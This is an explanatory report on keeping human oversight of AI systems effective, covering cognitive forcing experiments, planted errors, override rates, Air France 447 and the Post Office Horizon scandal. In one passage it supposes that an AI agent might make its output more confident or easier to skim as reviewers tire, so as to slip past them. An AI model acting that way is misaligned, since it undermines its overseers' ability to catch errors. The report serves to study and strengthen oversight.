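Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

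Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to record their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The results of these three forcing procedures did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
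| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance considerably, but participants with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small loss on the meals it got right cancelled most of the gain on the others. If the same rates applied to a better system, forcing would lower accuracy once the system was right more than about 79% of the time. That threshold is rough because it depends on a five-point difference between rounded averages.

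Participants rated the forcing procedures as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, though, they liked and trusted the forcing procedures only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and its replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed it, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. This suggests that forcing may give the most help to the people who need it least. But on the simpler task of picking the high-carbohydrate ingredient, the two groups gained about equally, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The people who enjoyed thinking were also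 the ones who liked and trusted the forcing procedures significantly less than the explanations.

### Later tests

Forcing procedures have not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such procedures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on language models' fabrications in which users had to read first, highlight text or form their own view. It warns that such procedures may even make automation bias worse.

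*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies of over-reliance have used multiple-choice decisions. But a language model may produce a ten-page report, and the user can hardly write her own version before reading it. She can still answer questions about how the model produced it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions with 214 people. Participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five office tasks, three of which contained errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the steps of each plan. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

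The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the "what if" group accepted the most. Neither differed significantly from the group with no questions, so the experiment does not show that either exercise helps. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a procedure based on users' preferences.

In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions exercise was associated with *less* accurate feedback than no exercise. This analysis also suggests people judged the faulty drafts more accurately than the sound ones, but the raw figures show the opposite. One possible reason is that right and wrong answers were swapped in the second analysis. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for either exercise.

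### When explanations help

One of the two broad approaches that *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes is to tell users more about the system's answer, rather than make them think first. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. They then accept more of its answers, whether correct or not, even though the explanations should let them see where the reasoning went wrong.

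Explanations and more detailed advice together had this effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations do help when checking them takes much less work than solving the problem. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so they have little reason to read an explanation carefully if checking it takes as much work as solving the problem.

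Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes. Participants had to pick the correct exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were laborious to solve but where the path was still fairly easy to follow. It did not detectably reduce over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, presumably because following it through the maze took too much effort. When the highlighted path turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

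Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, a check that always finds and corrects the error is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. If the AI is wrong on one maze in a hundred, the same check is worth only half a cent even at the higher rate. Another experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also found that financial stakes partly restored people's use of their own judgement.

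When an answer in the maze task was wrong, its explanation contained a visible fault. Many real explanations of wrong answers do not, and a language model can give a coherent argument for a false conclusion. In the housing claim, the caseworker could quickly check the explanation "income from two employers exceeds the limit" against the wage records and would find both wages there. But the explanation would not direct the caseworker to the letter that the system had ignored.

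### Displays of uncertainty and prompts to verify

Showing users which outputs are most likely to be wrong can also reduce the work of checking. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and marks 150 outputs as uncertain, including 80 of the errors. A reviewer can then find most of the errors by checking 15% of the outputs. If the marks are random, they will cover only about 15 errors, and a reviewer who relies on them will leave the other 85 unchecked.

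The usefulness of displaying uncertainty depends on how reliable the underlying estimate is. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable estimates are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems. One method is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree, but a model that repeatedly invents the same reference would look certain.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people also rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". This reduces over-reliance only if the model hedges mainly when it is wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

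Many chatbots tell users to double-check important information. This doesn't make checking any easier, and people may check less than they would without AI. In a study described in *The Decision to Verify*, people answering medical questions with AI checked facts less and did worse. Reminders may not work on language models either. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that instructions did not reliably stop the models from relying on false output from a code-analysis tool.

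A link to the exact passage that supports a claim would make the claim easier to check, but only if users open the link. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

### The price of friction

Thinking before accepting advice takes time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares ordinary recommendations with "hypothesis-driven" support, which helps people weigh possible answers without recommending one. Decisions took an average of 48.5 seconds with this support and 28.9 seconds with recommendations, and accuracy did not differ significantly. For someone who makes 150 such decisions a day, the extra time would add up to 49 minutes.

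The extra time may still have helped. Participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to give a positive answer in the test phase than in training, whereas those with hypothesis-driven support showed no such change. This difference would not show up in a comparison of overall accuracy.

People may also get used to the procedure and stop thinking, as happens in approval fatigue. *Who Does What?* mentions a similar "alert fatigue" among physicians. A caseworker who must record an answer for every claim might start typing "award" before opening the file. If nine claims in ten succeed, most of these answers will be right, so her manager may not notice the habit.

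Another objection is that users and companies will remove the friction. Buçinca and colleagues themselves expect users to resist it. A company that judges its chatbot by satisfaction ratings has a reason to remove anything that slows people down, and users of coding agents have often switched off permission requests. The objection is strongest for consumer products, because an annoyed user can move to a competitor. A benefits office can require its staff to record an answer, although a manager with a growing backlog may be tempted to drop the rule.

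Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. If forcing added 20 seconds to a decision, using it for 5% of 150 daily decisions would add less than three minutes a day. These cases are difficult to predict because doing so requires some idea of where the system is wrong. An office could instead select cases by how much harm an error would do, for example by requiring a recorded answer whenever a refusal could lead to someone losing their home.

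None of the experiments described here followed people for weeks. Buçinca and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the standard maze sessions about 20 minutes, and Ghosh and colleagues' about an hour. The benefits could fade as people get used to the procedure. They could also grow, because a caseworker who decides each claim before seeing the recommendation keeps practising the whole task. Bainbridge thought supervisors of automated systems lose this practice.

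An office that already records the answers staff give before seeing the system's advice could easily check whether they are still thinking claims through. It would compare a sample of those answers with the correct decisions in the first month and again after six months, using claims of similar difficulty. If the answers had become quicker and less accurate, staff would probably be giving them less thought. If accuracy had not fallen, the office would have some evidence that its staff could still decide claims without the system.

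## How organisations keep skills and checking alive

A benefits office may require caseworkers to record their own answer before they see the system's, but this only helps if they think about each claim first. Late in the afternoon, a tired caseworker may stop doing so without noticing, and training or on-screen prompts will not help much then. Organisations therefore need some measures that work whether or not the reviewer is alert. A rota can move the caseworker to other work at three o'clock even if she feels fine, and a colleague who decides the same claim separately may catch what she missed.

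Mitchell and colleagues include many such measures in an inventory for developers of AI agents and the organisations that use them. They argue that breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits stay effective even as a reviewer's judgement declines. They base this on earlier research into automation and attention, and report no trial of their own. The table lists the main measures for people and organisations. The last two are not in the inventory.

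| Measure | What the organisation does | Proposed or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Work without the system | Has staff do the task unaided at regular intervals | Airlines do it; nobody knows how much is enough |
| Planted errors | Inserts known errors and counts how many reviewers catch | Airport security does it; proposed for AI agents |
| Override rates and review times | Watches for reviewers who reject less or decide faster | Used in research on fatigue; proposed for AI agents |
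| Requests for evidence | Checks whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | New proposal |
| Changes in an agent's style | Checks whether output becomes easier to skim as the reviewer tires | New proposal |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Limits how long anyone reviews without a change | Proposed for AI agents from research on fatigue |
| Second reader | Has another person judge the case | Tested in breast screening |
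| Separate roles | Keeps approval away from people who gain by it | Proposed, from an argument about incentives |
| Outage drills | Switches the system off and has staff carry on | Proposed here by analogy with simulator training |
| Training posts | Keeps some routine work for juniors | Proposed, with indirect support from experiments on learning |

Airlines have dealt with these problems the longest, and one accident shows what can happen when a crew must take over a task it has never practised.

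### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic on autopilot. The captain was resting and two copilots were in charge. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The engines and controls still worked, and the displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most. The airline had a procedure for this fault, but neither copilot called for it.

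The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he returned, killing all 228 people on board.

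Neither copilot had trained in flight for manual handling at high altitude, or for the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. They had practised approaching a stall only at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. At cruising altitude, an aircraft flies much closer to the point where the stall warning sounds. Their training met the regulations of the time. In this respect, the accident is an example of never-skilling more than of deskilling, because nobody had taught the copilots the skill.

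Training was only part of the explanation. The BEA also criticised the cockpit's design, because the crew got no message that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low, and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Many of the crews who had met the same fault before had not applied the procedure either.

Official checks had given little warning of a problem with training or skill. Air France received about 80 inspections a year for 350,000 flights, and crews generally knew what the inspectors wanted to see. But an internal review had found that some long-haul or newly trained pilots had poor flying skills.

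A lower French court cleared Air France and the manufacturer, Airbus, in 2023, but an appeal court convicted both of corporate manslaughter in May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). Prosecutors had alleged poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) pointed out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019.

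### Manual flying since the accident

Regulators first responded with non-binding advice. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. The FAA's reasons, quoted in AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, were a rise in handling errors and a risk that constant automation would leave pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. A European bulletin, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), reported that some airlines required full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

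Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined the FAA's efforts. The auditors interviewed managers at nine airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp* reports. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time in flight. Yet it had no sufficient process for assessing their manual skills, according to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016). AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills* adds that the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying by hand more often.

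The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, including entire departures and arrivals at least periodically. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. This was reasonable, because a pilot short of hours might disconnect the autopilot in bad weather to meet a quota. But it left the amount of practice to the airline and the captain.

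Simulator training, by contrast, is compulsory. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilots* (2022), US airlines must train each pilot in a full flight simulator to do five things by hand:

- fly slowly;
- cope with the loss of reliable airspeed;
- fly a departure and an arrival on instruments;
- recover from an upset, such as an extreme nose-up attitude;
- recover from a bounced landing.

The second item is the fault that the crew of flight 447 faced. The FAA dates the rule on enhanced pilot training to November 2013, but Verville writes in *Loss of Control* that some of its simulator training requirements took effect only in March 2019 and the rest in March 2020, more than ten years after the accident.

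It is unclear whether pilots' skills have improved. The rule guarantees training but not better performance in an emergency, and accidents like this one are too rare for accident rates to show whether pilots have improved. In the Boeing 747 experiment by Casner and colleagues, conducted before the rule took full effect, pilots who had practised handling contradictory instrument readings in training did no better than the rest. Repeating that experiment with pilots trained under the new rule would be a fairer test than counting training hours.

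Practising only steering would also maintain the skill that held up best in that experiment. The FAA lists the study in its 2017 alert and counts knowledge, such as how an aircraft trades speed for height, as part of manual flying. An airline's own exercises may still fall short if pilots know what is coming. A pilot who knows that a session includes an airspeed failure can practise responding to it but not recognising it, and the crew of flight 447 first went wrong in recognising the problem. The BEA recommended adding surprise to training for this reason.

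### Regular work without the system

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes that office workers who use AI should have structured practice without it, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". The proposal is sensible, though the comparison makes the aviation rules sound stricter than they are, since the US requirement concerns simulators and regulators only encourage hand-flying on real flights. In the article's example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. If she drafted one contract a month herself, she would have to decide what belonged in it.

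A benefits office could instead withhold the system's recommendation in one claim out of 20, chosen at random. A caseworker who decides 30 claims a day would then decide about 330 a year on her own. The office could check a sample of those decisions for errors to see whether her unaided accuracy was falling. The claims she decides alone should include unusual ones, because a caseworker who practises only on easy claims may keep her speed but lose the ability to handle the cases where the system is most likely to fail.

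Nobody has established how much unaided practice is enough. If the Polish endoscopists had merely become less thorough on days without AI, more unaided days might not have helped them. An office that schedules unaided work should therefore measure how well people do it.

Mitchell and colleagues also expect such exercises to ensure that someone in the organisation still understands the work well enough to oversee it. The firm that withdrew its accounting software no longer had anyone who did, and regular manual calculations by even two of its accountants might have revealed the problem years earlier.

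### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that an organisation inserts among real outputs to see whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries". In airport baggage screening, software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and a message reveals that the threat was false after the screener responds or fails to respond. Supervisors can see what share of the false threats each screener finds.

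Planting errors lets an organisation estimate what share its staff miss, because it knows how many it planted, whereas it doesn't otherwise know how many errors there are to find. If an office plants 20 errors among the recommendations a caseworker reviews over three months and she catches 12, her estimated miss rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

Twenty errors are a small sample, however, so the 95% confidence interval for her miss rate runs from about 19% to 64%. If she had missed 80 out of 200, it would run from roughly 33% to 47%. One caseworker might take more than two years to meet 200 planted errors, but ten caseworkers with 20 each would give the office a similarly precise estimate for the group.

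Small samples also make it unfair to rank individuals. If 50 caseworkers each had a true catch rate of 60%, on average one of them would catch 7 or fewer of 20 errors by chance. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would probably be punishing someone for bad luck.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. If one output in 500 is wrong and each takes two minutes to check, even a perfect reviewer finds an error only about once every 17 hours. With errors planted in a further 2% of outputs, she would find one about every hour and a half. This should help if people pay less attention to systems that seldom fail, as the attentional account of automation bias holds. A small experiment by Bahner and colleagues also supports the idea, since trainees who had met wrong diagnoses during training later checked an aid more thoroughly. However, it did not test a steady supply of errors at work.

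The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. A misspelt name in a housing claim would not test whether a caseworker notices that the recommendation fails to account for a letter about a lost job. Errors that auditors have found in past cases make better tests. The office also needs to include recommendations it knows are right, or a caseworker could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

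Planted errors also create practical dangers. Someone must remove each one before it affects a claimant, and an AI agent must never run a planted command. A reviewer who finds a real error may also assume it is a test and not report it. Airports avoid this by using the message to show the screener straight away which threats were false.

### What a falling override rate means

Organisations often already record how many outputs their reviewers reject, so the override rate is easy to monitor. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether it declines over time or as the work becomes more complex, which could mean that reviewers are deferring to the agent. But the rate would also fall if the system improved and there was less to reject.

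A reviewer's override rate might fall from 6% in January to 3% in June. For simple arithmetic, this example assumes that she never rejects a correct output.

| Per 1,000 outputs | January | June, if the system improved | June, if she stopped looking so hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs she rejects | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 20 | 70 |
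| Planted errors caught out of 20, on average | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The override rate is the same in both versions of June, although more than three times as many errors get through in the second. Planted errors help the office tell the two apart because their number does not depend on how good the system is. If the reviewer still catches about 12 out of 20, the system has probably improved, but if she catches only 6, she is probably checking less well. Even a fall from 12 to 6 could just about be chance, so the office would need more planted errors, or results from several reviewers, before drawing a firm conclusion.

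Organisations can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors got through. If she rejected 30 wrong outputs in June and catches 60% of planted errors, there were probably about 50 wrong outputs, of which she missed 20. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the confidence interval for her catch rate implies that she missed anywhere from about 7 to 53.

Both explanations can be true, since a better system gives a reviewer fewer errors to find and so less reason to look. The errors that remain after an upgrade may also be subtler. A reviewer who catches planted errors of the old kind could still miss most of the new ones, so the office should plant the kinds of errors the current version makes.

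Review times can also be hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues see a warning sign when reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or when reviewers spend no longer on complex work than on simple work. The second sign is more convincing. A programmer who takes 40 seconds to approve a change to one line and 40 seconds to approve a change to 60 files can't have read the larger one properly. If her reviews get shorter over a year, that may only mean she has learned the job. Her results on planted errors would again help to show whether she has, or is checking less carefully.

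Their two new proposals are more speculative. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, on the view that a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other is to check whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show more signs of fatigue. This could reveal an agent that has adapted to tired reviewers, but it requires a reliable measure of fatigue, and agents may also write more simply because the task is simpler.

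### Shifts, rotation and handovers

According to Bainbridge, people's attention fades after about half an hour of monitoring when little happens, so someone who watches an AI agent for eight hours is unlikely to stay attentive throughout. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, dividing long-running tasks into shifts among several people, and rotating people between tasks. Organisations can also rotate people between the assisted and unassisted versions of the same job, which gives them practice as well as rest.

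General research on fatigue and attention supports limiting shifts, but it does not establish how long a shift should be when reviewing a particular system. Half an hour may suit someone watching a quiet monitoring screen but interrupt a reviewer in the middle of a long contract. A hospital or office could find a suitable length by comparing how many planted errors its staff catch in the first and fourth hours of a shift.

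Each change of person also requires a handover. The captain of flight 447 left the cockpit for a scheduled rest without giving specific instructions for crossing the stormy region ahead or saying clearly which copilot would replace him. The BEA concluded that this left the remaining crew with an uncertain strategy, although it did not find that a better handover would have changed what followed. Someone who takes over an AI agent's half-finished task needs time to learn its current state, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and a rota without overlap does not give them that time.

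### Second readers and separate roles

A second reviewer helps if she finds errors that the first missed. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 16%. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone, so a second reviewer helps much less than this calculation suggests. Suppose a quarter of the errors are invisible to both reviewers, and each independently catches 80% of the rest. Each still misses 40% alone, but together they miss 28%.

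A second reviewer has to judge the case before she learns what the first reviewer or the system decided. A manager who countersigns 200 approvals in an afternoon is not really reviewing them. The best evidence on this comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study that kept the radiologists' readings separate from the AI's.

Flight 447 also had a second pilot who was meant to monitor the flight path. He noticed the deviation late, and his calls for corrections were imprecise. Both copilots were looking at confusing instruments in the same few seconds, under the same stress, so their errors were far from independent. An aircraft in a stall leaves no time for a separate check, but a second reader of a benefits claim can work later, from the original file, and so has a better chance of catching what the first missed.

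Reviewing everything twice takes a lot of time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest an additional review for consequential actions, such as deleting a customer database. They also recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not be someone who benefits from the approval. For example, a programmer who wants to go home has a reason to accept the agent's code that a colleague from another team does not share. However, the colleague may know less about the project, so she needs the expertise and time to understand it before she can review the code properly.

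Separate roles do not help if the employer rewards both people for speed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also want organisations to drop targets that discourage scrutiny, such as maximising the number of outputs, and to reward careful review. If a company measures reviewers by cases closed per hour, two reviewers assigned to the same case could both rush to approve it.

### Drills for outages

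Organisations can plant errors to test whether staff notice when a system is wrong, and run outage drills to test whether staff can manage without it. In a drill, the organisation switches the system off for a morning or has staff work through past cases without it, and records what goes wrong. It may find that the paper forms are out of date or that only one person knows how to do the calculation.

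A drill also shows how much work the organisation can do by hand. If a benefits office decides 300 claims a day with its system and 90 without it, an outage of five working days would leave a backlog of 1,050 claims. Managers who know this in advance can choose which claims to handle first, such as those from people about to lose their homes. They might also find that 90 a day is acceptable for a week but disastrous for a month.

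The search for flight 447 shows why a drill should include people in other organisations. Radio contact often failed over that part of the ocean, so controllers took the aircraft's silence as normal. About six hours passed between the crew's next expected message and the first formal alert. Brazil and Senegal had no joint plan for search and rescue, and the controllers on each side waited for someone else to call. A drill within a single control room might not have exposed these problems, because each controller may have known their own job well.

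Staff who know the date of a drill can prepare for it, as in pilot training. An unannounced drill tests readiness better but could harm patients or claimants if it disrupts real work. A hospital could reasonably begin with announced drills on past cases, and later hold surprise drills in which a supervisor keeps access to the system and can step in.

### Training posts that keep routine work

Practice days and drills maintain skills people already have, but a junior lawyer who has never drafted a contract needs a job in which she drafts many, with someone experienced to correct them. Automation threatens such jobs because the simple contracts that used to go to juniors are also the easiest to hand to AI.

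In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, the management researcher Matt Beane says that AI lets senior engineers work faster but can harm younger workers who learn by collaborating with experts. A senior programmer who can get a routine function from an AI system in a minute has no immediate reason to ask a junior for it. This saves the firm an afternoon's wages, but the junior misses the chance to practise and to get the senior's comments on her work.

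A training post reserves some routine work for trainees to do without AI. A law firm that handles 1,000 routine contracts a year might keep 150 for its three trainees, who would each draft 50 without AI before using it on the rest. They could also practise judging AI output by comparing their finished drafts with the AI's versions. Beane argues that organisations should design the technology around developing skills from the start, rather than react once those skills are lost.

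In randomised experiments, learners who were given finished work by AI often learned less than those who did the work themselves. This supports having trainees do routine work, but only indirectly, because none of the experiments tested a training post over several years. Routine work also doesn't always teach much. A trainee may learn most of what routine contracts can teach her from the first 20 and nothing from the next 30, so the firm should move her on to harder ones when her drafts no longer need correcting.

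### Surveillance and gaming

Tracking override rates, review times and responses to planted errors requires an employer to record how people work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could collect data to support reviewers and then use it to judge their performance. They also point to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it.

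Reviewers can game each measure. Those who must reject at least 5% of outputs can reject some at random. Those with a minimum review time can leave the file open while they do something else, and those who face planted errors may learn to recognise them or warn one another. The BEA described similar behaviour at French airlines, where crews under inspection generally avoided the deviations and poor teamwork that inspectors were looking for. A manager who sees only the scores may conclude that oversight has improved.

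Some metrics are weak even if nobody games them. Jacob Sherson and Janet Rafner of Aarhus University argue in Communications of the ACM that organisations should track human capacity alongside technical capacity, using factors such as employees' confidence in working with AI. Tracking human capacity is a good idea, but confidence is a poor measure of it. People using AI often overestimate how well they have done, so rising confidence might be a reason for concern.

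How an employer uses the results affects how likely staff are to cheat. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A caseworker has little reason to cheat if she expects a break, but a strong reason if she expects to lose her bonus. The office could also report results only for teams, delete individual records after a few months and agree the rules with staff beforehand. Team figures would usually be enough to show whether checking had declined, and with 20 planted errors per person, individual figures would be too imprecise to justify much else.

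## Legal duties of human oversight and how oversight has failed

Planted errors and audits are only useful to an organisation that wants to know when its system is wrong. The UK's state-owned Post Office used evidence from its accounting software, Horizon, to prosecute people who ran its branches, and did not tell them about faults it knew the software had.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Subpostmasters run local Post Office branches under contract, and most are self-employed. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied. They regularly counted their cash and compared it with the amount shown on Horizon. If the branch held £20,000 and Horizon showed £24,000, the Post Office usually demanded the £4,000 difference from the subpostmaster.

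A fault discovered in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland, shows how Horizon could report a shortfall when no money was missing. A subpostmaster recording £8,000 in cash pressed Enter again because the screen had frozen. Horizon recorded the sum four times, so it showed £24,000 more cash than the branch had. Subpostmasters could not see the underlying logs, and Fujitsu's engineers could change a branch's accounts remotely.

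Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* puts the number at more than 700, probably because it counts only the Post Office's own prosecutions. Courts had convicted 90 in the 11 years before 1999, so the rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. A subpostmaster with one unexplained shortfall could not see this pattern. Better records might have exposed more real theft, but a rise this large should have made the Post Office ask whether its new computers were wrong.

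Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did challenge the software. Her lawyers had a computer expert, but they never obtained the full records of Horizon's faults. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

A group of 555 subpostmasters eventually sued, and in 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had faults that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024. The public inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). By 30 September 2026 over 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's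 *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, so the people deciding whether to trust Horizon worked for an organisation that would suffer if the system proved unreliable. The company says in *Horizon & Inquiry* that it has brought no private prosecutions since 2015. It still has a say in appeals and is opposing some that involve Capture, an earlier accounting program. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders quotes the company's chairman, Nigel Railton, arguing that it is unclear how far those convictions relied on Capture and that there seems to be other evidence. He could be right about a particular case, but an independent commission has already reviewed the cases and referred them to the Court of Appeal. The government's advisory board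 on Horizon compensation calls the company's conflict of interest "blatant".

The inquiry has not yet published most of its findings. Williams wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), that the remaining five volumes were still some months away.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set two conditions for prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record, according to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). There had to be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the record inaccurate. The computer also had to have been working properly, apart from any faults that could not have affected the record.

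In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it. The article cites Paul Marshall, who says the Commission wrongly believed that most computer errors are obvious to the operator and that most come from the operator's input. Horizon's faults were often invisible to subpostmasters, who needed the Post Office's own records to show that the software might be wrong.

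It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Solicitors Journal calls the change in the law "fatal" for the subpostmasters, while Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says the presumption apparently was not invoked in Horizon cases but still affected them. The old test was also easy to pass. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, and held that the prosecution did not need a computer expert. A Post Office employee might have vouched for Horizon in a similar way.

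Under section 69, the defence would still have had a witness to question about the system. But the Post Office's failure to disclose known faults probably did more damage than the presumption, because defendants could not rebut the presumption with evidence they had never seen. The company already had a legal duty to disclose such evidence. Abolishing the presumption would therefore help only if courts also made prosecutors hand over error records.

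The government's call for evidence on the presumption closed in April 2025. It proposed that any reform cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exclude what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It classed breathalyser readings as recorded evidence, although a breathalyser calculates its result.

The main official worry is that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working, which the Ministry of Justice noted according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Mayer Brown points out that civil courts lost their equivalent of section 69 in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. This suggests that courts can manage without either rule, though civil courts do not handle large numbers of speeding cases.

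In March 2026 members of the House of Lords debated an amendment on computer evidence to the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), they expected the government to act through the rules of court procedure and leave the legal presumption on computer evidence in place. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The minister, Baroness Levitt, called the amendment "extremely important". The Bill became law on 8 May 2026, according to UK Parliament. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, said work is under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".

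### Robodebt and the removal of human checks

The Post Office kept investigators and lawyers but did not let them question Horizon properly. In Australia, the government removed a human check altogether. Its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments by taking a person's annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over 26 fortnights.

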